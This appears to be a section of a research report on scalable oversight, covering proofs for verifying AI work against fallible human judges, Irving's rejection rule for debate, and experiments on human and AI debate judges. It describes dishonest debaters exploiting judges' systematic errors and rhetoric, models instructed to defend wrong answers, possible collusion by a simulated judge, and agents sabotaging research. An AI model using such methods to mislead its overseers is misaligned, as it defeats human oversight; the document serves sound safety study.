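If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the sample misses all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}$, which is below 14%. For ε = 1/6, the verifier needs twelve human answers, however many queries M makes. If at most εℓ entries are false, the verifier may miss them, but they can't have changed M's output.

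The other two versions for robust computations work even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads a few positions of a long string and rejects, with high probability, if the string is far from every acceptable one. The verifier may accept a string that is nearly acceptable. This weaker guarantee is enough for a robust M because, if M rejects on the true answers, every list that would make it accept differs from the true list in more than a fraction ε of places.

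If M's questions are all known in advance, the true list is fixed before the conversation begins, although nobody has written it down. At the end of the proof, Alice supplies the entries the verifier requests. He checks the answers with people, and she proves separately that the corresponding questions are M's.

Questions that depend on earlier answers give Alice a way to cheat. Suppose people first say which of the 400 caffeine studies are relevant, and then look for flaws only in those. A proof of proximity lets Alice misstate a few of the first answers, and different misstatements lead to different questions about flaws. If she could wait until the verifier requested particular entries, she could choose misstatements to suit his request. Chen and colleagues therefore make her send a *checksum* of each level of questions and answers at the start. The checksum uses an error-correcting code,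 so that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum. This commits Alice to one list, even though the verifier never reads the whole list.

The table gives the number of human answers for each version. The parameter σ sets how reliable the result should be, and d is the number of levels of dependent questions. The second row leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Liar's computing power | Human answers | Chance of accepting a false claim |
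|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions fixed in advance | unlimited | proportional to σ/ε | $2^{-\sigma}$ |
| ε-robust, d levels of questions | unlimited | about σd/ε | $2^{-\sigma}$ |
| ε-robust, any dependence | limited | 2/ε | 1/2 |
| Low-degree oracle | limited | 1 | negligible |

Ten runs in a row reduce a chance of 1/2 to about one in a thousand, but require 20/ε answers. In the first two rows, the verifier also does machine work that grows with εℓ. A designer can reduce this work by using a smaller ε than M can tolerate, but then has to ask people more questions (own analysis).

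Alice cannot replace the conversation with a certificate that anyone can check later. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that if the verifier of such a certificate makes far fewer oracle queries than M does, he has a non-negligible chance of accepting a false claim. This holds however long the certificate is, and even if M is a majority vote with a clear margin. The proof starts with an oracle that answers yes to every query, then switches enough of the answers the verifier doesn't check to make the majority no. The verifier still accepts because the answers he sees haven't changed.

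### An oracle with algebraic structure

In the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, and they assume nothing about M. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all of M's questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the verifier will almost certainly catch any false answer. In the preprint of their impossibility result, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) had already contrasted the random oracle with other kinds of oracle for which researchers have built short proofs.

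This suits a database better than a judge. A standard construction extends any database to such a polynomial, but a random point usually matches no question in the original data. A person can say whether study 212 is flawed, but she can't answer at a point between two studies. In principle, her answers, including the mistaken ones, define a polynomial. But computing its value at a random point would generally require her answer to every possible question (own analysis). Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

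### A judge who doesn't always give the same answer

All four protocols assume that the oracle gives the same answer every time, and they reject after one mismatch. People are less consistent. If raters depart from their usual answer 5% of the time, an honest Alice has only a 54% chance of passing twelve spot checks.

The verifier can fix this by sampling 100 entries and accepting if at most eleven answers don't match (own calculation). An honest Alice then passes 99.6% of the time. If a sixth of her entries are false, about 20 answers fail to match on average, and she passes 1.3% of the time. Fresh noise therefore raises the number of human answers needed from twelve to a hundred, but the method still works.

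### An error budget

Fixed errors are different, because the verifier compares Alice's entries with the judge's answers and doesn't know which of those are wrong. Suppose that M's questions are fixed in advance and that M gives the right output as long as at most a fraction ε of the answers differ from the correct ones. If the judge is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of them, and Alice can alter a fraction $\varepsilon_2$ without the verifier noticing, the answers that M effectively uses can be wrong in $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of all places. The right output is guaranteed only if

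$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\le\varepsilon.$$

The judge's mistakes and Alice's lies therefore use up the same budget (own derivation).

Suppose the caffeine review covers 1,000 studies, 667 of them really support the conclusion, and M goes with the majority. Removing the majority takes 167 wrong answers, so M tolerates 166. The table shows how many lies M can still tolerate if all the judge's mistakes favour the liar. The last column gives the number of different studies the verifier must check to have a 99% chance of catching Alice if she tells more lies than that (own calculation).

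| Judge's wrong answers | Lies that do no harm | Spot checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 166 | 25 |
| 50 | 116 | 37 |
| 100 | 66 | 65 |
| 150 | 16 | 236 |
| 166 | 0 | 990 |

The cost rises slowly up to an error rate of about 10%, then steeply, and 167 mistakes by the judge are enough to reverse the result even if Alice never lies. Mistakes that don't favour either side do much less damage. If 10% of the judge's answers are wrong at random, about 633 studies still appear to support the conclusion, and Alice would need 133 lies to remove the majority instead of 67.

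The spot checks can't reveal $\varepsilon_1$, so the designer has to estimate it separately, for example by giving raters studies whose flaws are already known. The relevant rate is the one among the answers that M uses, which may be much higher than the rate in a general test of the raters.

A systematic error within the budget does no harm, even if Alice knows about it. This protection comes from M and doesn't depend on having a single prover. A debate that reliably returned M's output would also be correct, because M's output is correct despite the judge's mistakes (own analysis).

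### How many tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues call robustness natural because humans make mistakes. Human error is a good reason to want a robust M, but it doesn't show that M is robust for the tasks people care about.

The paper's opening example is not robust. A language model writes a long legal contract, and someone has to verify that every passage is correct. If one of 400 passages is bad, changing the answer about that passage turns a rejection into an acceptance. Twelve random checks would find the bad passage 3% of the time (own calculation). A safety case, a proof or a program's source code can fail in the same way. A survey of evidence is different because a single study usually doesn't decide the question.

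Chen and colleagues leave open whether anyone can turn their suggested remedies, rephrasing and majority votes, into a theory. The simplest kind of vote doesn't work (own analysis). Suppose that eleven people judge each passage of the contract, which gives 4,400 answers. To hide the bad passage, Alice now has to change six answers instead of one. But the share of answers she has to falsify falls from 0.25% (one of 400) to 0.14% (six of 4,400). The same calculation applies to any M, because a panel multiplies the total number of answers by its size, but multiplies the number Alice has to falsify by only just over half its size.

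Treating the panel's verdict as one answer is better. Each spot check then requires eleven human answers, $\varepsilon$ stays the same, and the panel makes fewer mistakes than one rater would. Polling can therefore reduce $\varepsilon_1$, but it can't increase $\varepsilon$.

How far polling reduces $\varepsilon_1$ depends on whether raters make the same errors. Suppose again that individual raters are wrong 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 70% of the time on misleading ones. If one question in ten is misleading, a single rater makes about 250 mistakes on the 1,000 studies, which is over the budget of 166. A panel of eleven makes about 103, which leaves room for 63 lies. If one question in five is misleading, the panel makes about 194 mistakes, and a larger panel would make about 200 (own calculation). Polling therefore keeps this review within budget only if fewer than about one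 question in six misleads most raters.

Rephrasing has a better chance against a shared belief, but only if the new question makes people think differently. The rater who sees no harm in a third of the participants dropping out will probably give the same answer if someone writes "33%" instead. She might do better if asked whether the students who left were sleeping badly, because that question doesn't depend on her view about dropouts. Someone who understands the problem with dropouts would then have to write a rule for M that connects the new answer to the study's reliability.

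### Checks that a person may carry out wrongly

Zhang and colleagues' *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also uses a single prover but makes the human the verifier. She checks a language model's replies one at a time, rejects its claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Their theorems need three numbers for each round:

- If the claim is false and she carries out the check correctly, it passes with probability at most q, whatever the model replies.
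- She carries out the check correctly with probability at least c.
- If the claim is true, an honest model gives an adequate reply with probability at least a.

A check as she actually performs it then passes a false claim with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

She keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. She accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if she wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time. If the claim is false, the score does not grow on average, because a failed check sets it to zero often enough to cancel the gains. It therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however she decides when to stop, just as a gambler who starts with one coin and has no advantage has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 coins.

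A true claim is accepted with probability at least the product of a and c over all the rounds, if the reviewer has time for enough checks. Each extra check therefore makes the reviewer less likely to accept true claims as well as false ones, and sometimes very few choices for the number of checks meet both targets. In one example, a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, and the reviewer tests the result with random combinations of columns. A wrong result fails at least half of these tests. With assumed values for human reliability, five checks keep false acceptance below 5% and true acceptance above 90%. With four checks, the bound on false acceptance is 6.5%, and with six, the guaranteed acceptance rate for a true claim falls below 90%.

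The result is much worse in a second example, where a model proposes a conference schedule with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements and checks one at random in each round. A single conflict may violate only one requirement, so q is 0.99. If she gets 90% of checks right, she needs 332 passes to reach the 5% target, and an honest model would have almost no chance of passing every round. Zhang and colleagues note that checking the whole list once would be quicker.

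A wrong entry anywhere in the multiplied table shows up in half of the possible tests, while a conflict in the schedule shows up in only one out of 100. The contract has the same weakness. The low-degree polynomials work so well because they also spread every error over almost all the places the verifier might check. Ordinary arguments rarely have this structure, and without it, sampling finds widespread errors but not isolated ones.

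### Mistakes that depend on each other

The theorems require the bound on the reviewer's reliability to hold in every round, after any earlier exchange, and for the particular question and reply in front of her. It also has to hold when the model gives accurate replies in a form that makes them hard to check. This may be harder to establish than independence between rounds, which the theorems do not assume.

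An average success rate doesn't establish this. Suppose that nine reviewers in ten carry out every check correctly, while the tenth misunderstands the instructions and passes everything (this report's example). The average reviewer is then right 90% of the time. With q = 1/2 and c = 0.9, ten checks by one reviewer would appear to let a false claim through 0.25% of the time. The true figure is just over 10%, because the tenth reviewer accepts every claim, and adding checks would hardly reduce that figure. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is not evidence for the bound they need.

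A fixed error on one kind of question is enough to break the guarantee. If the rater in the caffeine review always gets the check on dropout rates wrong, then c is zero whenever that check comes up, $\bar q$ is 1, and a pass provides no assurance. If the designer leaves dropout rates out of the checks, no remaining check can expose a study whose only flaw is its dropout rate, and q is 1 (own analysis). The designer would also have to know about the rater's error beforehand to exclude that check.

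### Tests without people

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one language model defends an answer and a weaker or different model, rather than a human, acts as the verifier. The verifier chooses its own challenges and applies no threshold rule, so the results can't confirm the theorems, but they show how often such a verifier accepts a wrong answer that the defender never revises.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers by the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers without change, but also 7 of 47 wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues then gave Sonnet the correct answers and told it to argue for wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The difference between 12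 and 18 is small enough to be chance.

The same pair did much worse on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the correct ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was correct. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified GPT-5.5's answers and accepted 73% of the correct ones but also 37% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. In their model, that would mean a low c or a high q, and there might be no review length that meets both targets.

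Any value for c is a guess without data on how people check claims. A proposed study would record every check, whether the model supplied usable evidence, and whether the reviewer made a mistake. It would compare a single check of the whole claim with a series of small checks that take the same total time.

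## A judge with unknown systematic errors

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes the claim that the judge must be competent to assess the outcome of a debate. This judge is simulated by an AI model that stands in for people during training, so Buhl and colleagues split the claim in two. The human verdicts must have limited systematic error compared with reality, and the model's verdicts must have limited systematic error compared with the human ones.

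Random error appears in neither half because it is expected to average out. A judge who errs at random in 10% of debates still rewards honesty in the other 90%, but a judge who is wrong in every debate about dropout rates always rewards the lie on that topic (own example).

As a later safeguard, Buhl and colleagues would use a research paper by the AI agent only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of approving a false paper, requiring ten debates reduces the risk to one in ten billion (own calculation). But if the judge never recognises the paper's flaw, the paper passes all ten.

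Evidence for either half of the claim would be incomplete. Researchers can check human verdicts for known biases, but people may have biases that nobody has noticed. The simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues propose tests to show that the simulated judge can't deceive in this way, but they leave open whether this approach would work for a very capable model.

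They also don't know how much systematic error is acceptable. Because nobody can tell where the judge fails, they assume every remaining error has the worst possible result and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. In an example of our own, an agent takes 2,000 actions in one run, and 1% of them are bad ones that training failed to prevent. Those 20 bad actions are tolerable if sabotage requires 100, but not if it requires 10.

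One improvement they suggest is to let debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Irving, one of the four, worked out a version of this idea the same month in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

### The rejection rule

Irving starts with a procedure N that would be safe if the judge made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with a real judge. He wants to add an assumption G about the judge and find a protocol that is safe whenever G holds. The designer could change the debate, or keep the debate unchanged and turn N into a more robust procedure M.

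His candidate for G is that the judge, $H: X \to \Delta Y$, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. He leaves errors on known questions to other methods. He wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, testable by experiment and convenient for proofs.

In his protocol, Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a classifier $R: X \to \{0,1\}$ that marks some questions for rejection, subject to

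$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1]\le\varepsilon.$$

Bob may replace the judge's answer to any marked question that comes up in the debate with any other answer. Irving states that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds despite errors on a fraction ε of questions.

He gives no proof, but false claims fail for a simple reason (own derivation). If G holds, Bob is allowed to mark the set of the judge's wrong answers, so he can replace each one with the correct answer. The debate then proceeds as if the judge had made no mistakes, even if Alice knows all the judge's errors in advance.

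### What the rule costs an honest debater

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 100 questions about caffeine research and ε is 5%, so Bob can change five answers (my example). Alice truthfully claims that caffeine improves learning because most of 40 studies support it. The judge agrees that 27 do. Bob changes five of those yes answers to no, but the remaining 22 are still a majority of the 40, so Alice wins.

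Alice could instead base the same conclusion on one large trial, arguing that it had no serious flaws, that its participants were typical students and that its test measured learning. The judge agrees with all three statements. Bob then changes one of the judge's answers, and Alice loses even though all three statements were true.

The table adds cases in which the judge makes five mistakes of her own (own calculation).

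| Alice's argument | True supporting answers | According to the judge | After Bob's changes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 40 studies | 27 | 27 | 22 | Alice |
| Majority of 40 studies | 18 | 23 | 18 | Bob |
| Majority of 40 studies | 27 | 22 | 17 | Bob |
| Majority of 40 studies | 31 | 26 | 21 | Alice |
| All three steps must hold | 3 | 3 | 2 | Bob |

In the second row, only 18 studies support the claim, but the judge wrongly counts five more, perhaps because she overlooks their dropout rates. Alice would win without the rule, but with it Bob corrects the five wrong answers and Alice loses.

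In the third row, the judge's mistakes count against a true claim, and Bob adds five more changes in the same direction. He is rewarded for winning, not for correcting the judge, so he makes his changes where they hurt Alice most. To be certain of winning, an honest Alice needs an argument that survives wrong answers on a fraction 2ε of the questions, ε from the judge and ε from Bob. In this example, she needs 31 supporting studies instead of 21.

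Alice's defeat therefore doesn't mean her claim is false. If the developer runs a second debate in which she defends the opposite claim, she may lose that one too, leaving the developer without a verdict. It makes sense to have her defend whichever claim would do more harm if the judge wrongly accepted it, such as "this new safety method works" (own analysis).

As an argument gets deeper, errors on a rapidly shrinking share of its leaves can be enough to overturn the verdict. This follows from a lemma that Li and colleagues proved for their lower bound on human queries. Let s be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole argument, treated as a function of its leaf answers. For any distribution of weight over the leaves, errors on some group with at most 1/s of the total weight can overturn the verdict. If each level has a sensitivity of 4 and no two leaves contain the same question, s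 is at least $4^d$ for an argument with d levels, so that group has at most $4^{-d}$ of the weight.

At best, then, Alice's argument holds for an ε of just under 25% with one level, 1.6% with three and 0.1% with five (own calculation). If ε is 1%, she can't go beyond three levels, even with a judge who makes no mistakes. Tasks that people can't check directly may well need more than three levels.

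### Which questions count

Irving calls his own protocol misleading as stated, because everything depends on which distribution μ is. It could be a *natural* distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the *induced* distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. A judge who rarely errs on the natural distribution may often err on the induced one.

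Suppose a rater gets 90% of questions about dropout rates wrong and all others right (own example). If dropout questions make up 0.8% of her normal work, her overall error rate is 0.72%, which satisfies G with ε = 1%. If trained debaters end 60% of their debates on a dropout question, she gets the final question wrong in 54% of all their debates.

G and Bob's limit both refer to μ, and the protocol works as intended only if they refer to the same one (own analysis).

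| Where the judge's errors are rare | How the developer measures Bob's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions | False claims fail, but Bob has the last word on every rare topic |
| Ordinary questions | Questions in debates | Lies can win |
| Questions in debates | Questions in debates | False claims fail, and Bob can't take over a whole topic that often comes up |

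In the first row, Bob's 1% covers every question about dropouts, so he can correct all of the rater's mistakes. But he can also overrule her when she is right, so Alice can't establish anything that depends on a dropout rate. In the second row, Bob can change at most 1% of the answers that come up in debates, but the judge gets 54% of them wrong.

The third row is the most useful but requires the strongest assumption. Irving notes that the developer can always infer the induced distribution from the trained debaters' behaviour. The developer must still assume that the judge is nearly always right on that distribution, and training could undermine this assumption. If Alice discovers a weakness in the judge and steers more debates towards it, the judge's error rate on the induced distribution rises, but Bob's limit stays at ε (own analysis).

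### A saved copy of Bob

Even with the right μ, Bob can't simply write down which questions he rejects. If questions are 100 bits long, there are about $10^{30}$ of them. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, which checks a debater's consistency by questioning separate copies of it:

1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The developer saves Bob's internal state at that point. Irving calls this saved copy Cliff.
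3. To find out whether Bob rejects the judge's answer to some question y, the developer asks Cliff, then resets him to the saved state.
4. The developer draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob sets the answer whenever Cliff rejects the question.

Because of the resets, Cliff's decision about one question can't depend on the others he has heard, so he behaves like a fixed classifier. Checking him takes little effort because it needs no human answers. About 1,700 sampled questions are enough to distinguish a rejection rate of 1% from one of 2%, with an error rate of around 5% either way (own calculation).

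Alice and Bob both continue from the point where the developer saved Cliff, so they know what he will reject. An honest Alice can use this knowledge to choose her argument (own analysis). If she has six three-step arguments that share no questions, and Bob can reject only five questions, at least one of the six will have no rejected questions.

The construction is incomplete because, as Irving says, Cliff has to work out a lot in advance. Suppose questions about dropouts make up 3% of μ and Cliff may reject only 1% of μ. He has to pick which third of the dropout questions will matter before he knows where the debate will go, and stick to that choice across conversations he can't remember.

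Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree of sub-claims, but he didn't see how to do it. The obvious method, dividing the rejections among the branches, is difficult because different branches can lead to the same question, and Cliff would have to treat that question the same way each time. For example, a question about how dropouts affect year-long trials might come up under both study 212 and study 305.

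If the debaters have limited computing power, the equilibrium reflects only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. Irving's intuition was that something meaningful would still hold, though he wasn't confident. There is some reason for optimism about systematic errors (own analysis), because a rule like "She approves studies whatever their dropout rate" is short, and if Alice can learn it from past verdicts, an equally capable Bob probably can too. Fixed errors without a pattern are harder for Bob to describe, but also harder for Alice to predict.

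### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, raised two problems in the comments on Irving's post. He first asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, for instance when a team of experts takes much longer over a question. If the developer also knows μ, which Irving admits is hard, comparing the judge with such a team gives some information about ε. To be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 1% of questions, the developer would need to compare them on 299 randomly drawn questions and find no disagreement (own calculation). At 20 expert hours per question, that is about 6,000 hours, which a large laboratory could afford.

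However, this test measures disagreement with experts rather than error. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of open research problems, describes human biases as highly correlated over time and between judges. If the experts share the rater's belief about dropouts, the test won't reveal it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. More time and a larger team should help with limited attention, but not necessarily with moral blind spots.

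Irving's other reply was that the developer could choose ε by its effect on the system's usefulness, raising ε until it starts to hinder progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lowering it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expected to need similar compromises for many safety settings.

This gives the developer as much protection as the task allows, but that may not be enough to cover the judge's errors. Suppose, to use my own example, that research stalls once ε exceeds 0.5%, but the judge is wrong on 2% of questions. Bob can then correct at most a quarter of her errors, by weight. The developer would see a productive system and have no sign that some of its results depend on the errors Bob couldn't correct.

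Dai's second objection was that Bob could target the few answers that matter. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any given program eventually stops. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on T, so Bob can reject the oracle's answers about all of those. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and he asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

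Irving's reply dealt with ε and didn't address the analogy. The analogy describes an extreme case, in which μ covers far more questions than any one argument uses. This makes G easy to believe but leaves Alice unable to win. If μ is restricted to the questions likely to arise in debates about caffeine studies, Bob can no longer reject everything relevant. But G is then a much stronger claim about the judge, and Dai's first objection becomes harder to answer (own analysis).

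Dai also asked what kinds of question have arguments that survive the rule. The calculations above suggest shallow arguments with plenty of independent evidence.

### Has anyone proved or tested the rule?

No published paper appears to have done either by October 2026. UK AISI lists a related open problem, whether the estimator in prover–estimator debate could block questions that exploit systematic human bias. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published that protocol a month after Irving's post. They limited the debaters' computing power but treated the judge's answers as correct.

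The closest proved result is the sensitivity debate of Li and colleagues, in which Alice loses immediately if her argument is too fragile. That restriction excludes many arguments that Bob could defeat by rejecting a few answers. But Bob can't overrule the judge in their protocol, so Alice can still benefit from sub-claims that lead to her weak spots. The rejection rule would let Bob correct those answers, so combining the two protocols seems worth trying.

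Guan and colleagues proved a theorem about a protocol similar to Cliff, in which a verifier questions a single AI system and can reset it to a saved state, so that its answer to one question doesn't depend on the others. For ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed, an AI system with unlimited computing power gets a wrong output accepted at most a third of the time. The verifier needs a number of oracle answers roughly proportional to 1/ε.

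The proof fails if the system can access storage that the verifier doesn't reset. Cliff would also require resetting all storage, since a model that could keep notes between questions would no longer act as a fixed classifier.

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol, using the fallible digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation queried the classifier on many random selections of six pixels from an image and took a majority vote on whether they came from a particular digit. The largest version made 67 million queries, and the verifier confirmed its output with about 80. Saving and resetting a model is therefore practical, at least on this scale. But nobody in this protocol can overrule the oracle, so if the classifier mistakes most selections from a badly written 4 for a 9, the verifier confirms that the digit is a 9 (own analysis).

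*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites Irving's post as a reason to study the limits of human judgment. The paper reports five experiments with 507 people, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Experiments like these can help estimate how often judges err and on what, which is the information G needs.

Researchers could first test the rule itself without human judges (own suggestion). They could give an AI judge a known blind spot, for example by instructing it to ignore dropout rates, and train debaters with and without the right to reject 1% of its answers. They would then measure how many lies and how many true claims the rule stops.

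## What experiments show about real judges' errors

The guarantees discussed so far depend on facts about people that can't be proved mathematically. Majority votes require judges who err independently, and debate requires that judges' errors don't favour the dishonest side. A limit such as Irving's ε is useful only if somebody can measure how often judges are wrong. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions on people and on AI models used in their place.

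### Can debate correct a false belief?

The first experiments on debate gave mixed results. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help judges answer questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also help weaker judges in that setting. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over asking the judge directly when nothing was hidden from the judge.

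The 2026 experiments deal more directly with people's prior beliefs. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. A participant might believe at first that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the main debate experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read three short turns from each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

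Accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after, a change that would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028). In a separate group, accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% before to 48.8% after.

The percentages imply that only 92 people took part in the main debate experiment. Their accuracy began below 50%, so they would have improved even by discarding their old beliefs and guessing. Their final accuracy was not significantly higher than chance (p about .18) or than the consultancy group's (own calculations). The result shows that debate can lead judges to give up false beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that they then reach the truth.

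The same set of debates had very different effects on AI judges. The table covers models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
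| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

GPT-5.2's improvement is statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline is not. The two changes differ by about 12 points, or roughly 2.7 standard errors (own calculation). They are the highest and lowest of five commercial models, so chance may explain part of the gap. The commercial models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which left little room for debate to help. Gemma, a small open model, had room to improve but got much worse.

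### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more specific account of when AI judges benefit from debate. One model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The experiments used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairings of debaters with judges. For comparison, the first model also defended its own answer without a critic.

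The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These judges scored within three points of the critic. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no such advantage. One of those judges checked the answer itself in 67–82% of reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

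If judges follow a good critic this closely, most of their errors will be the critic's. That did little harm here because the critics could agree with a correct answer, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object. A critic trained to win every debate would object to correct answers too, and the same judge might believe it (own analysis).

Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference, because the whole improvement came from the critic's first message. At least in this setting, longer debates did not correct the judges' remaining mistakes.

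### Rhetoric helps whichever side uses it

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 participants each judged one AI-written debate about one of four detective stories and earned a bonus for picking the culprit. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies, or exploit *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first.

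| Change to one side's arguments | Shift in verdicts towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant, and the data don't show that any technique works better than another. The shift is half the difference between debates in which one side uses a technique and debates in which the other side does. The honest side therefore does about 17 points worse when the dishonest side uses the technique than when the honest side uses it (own calculation).

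The techniques worked for either side, so the experiment doesn't show that judges' errors favour liars. The result is evidence that the weight on persuasion is above zero in the earlier model, where the judge responds to both persuasion and quality. Some techniques may still be easier for a liar to use, since an honest debater can write at length but can't argue fallaciously and stay entirely honest (own analysis).

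The 8.6-point estimate may overstate the effect of this kind of rewriting in general, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. But a debater trained on thousands of human verdicts could probably find more effective methods than these fixed recipes.

People who recognised which side had used a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests warnings might help, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have found fault with the side they had already rejected (own analysis). Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This is also only a correlation, but an experiment could easily test whether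 telling judges to look for physical evidence makes them more accurate.

### Separating a judge's sensitivity from her bias

In the detective experiment, speaking order made the largest difference. Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Reporting only the average of about 52% would hide this gap. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, provides a way to describe this difference.

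Suppose that a debate leaves the judge with an impression of how strong the first speaker's case is. Her impressions vary from debate to debate along a bell curve, and the whole curve lies higher by an amount d′ when the first speaker is right. She picks the first speaker whenever her impression exceeds some threshold. Let H be the share of debates in which she picks the first speaker when that speaker is right, and F the share in which she does so when that speaker is wrong. Then

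$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big],$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The value of d′ measures *sensitivity*, her ability to tell the two cases apart. The value of c measures *bias*, which is zero for a neutral judge and negative for one who leans towards the first speaker.

In the detective experiment, participants picked the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right (H = 0.63). When the first speaker was wrong, participants were right 41% of the time, so they picked the first speaker the other 59% of the time (F = 0.59). The corresponding z values are 0.33 and 0.23, which give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.10 and a bias (c) of about −0.28. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be right about 52% of the time (own calculation), compared with 69% for an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1.

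Order bias and low sensitivity need different remedies. If 101 such judges voted independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time when the honest side spoke first, but only about 3% of the time when it spoke second. Showing half the judges one order and half the other would cancel the bias, but sensitivity would still be so low that the panel would need about 1,600 judges to be right 95% of the time (own calculations).

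These figures hold only if the speaking order caused the difference. There were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in any given story. The two stories in which the innocent suspect's accuser went first may just have been harder, in which case changing the order would not help.

The distinction also makes the results with AI critics more convincing. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Their sensitivity therefore improved, since a critic that only made them more suspicious would have led them to reject more right answers too.

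### Trusting the system under review

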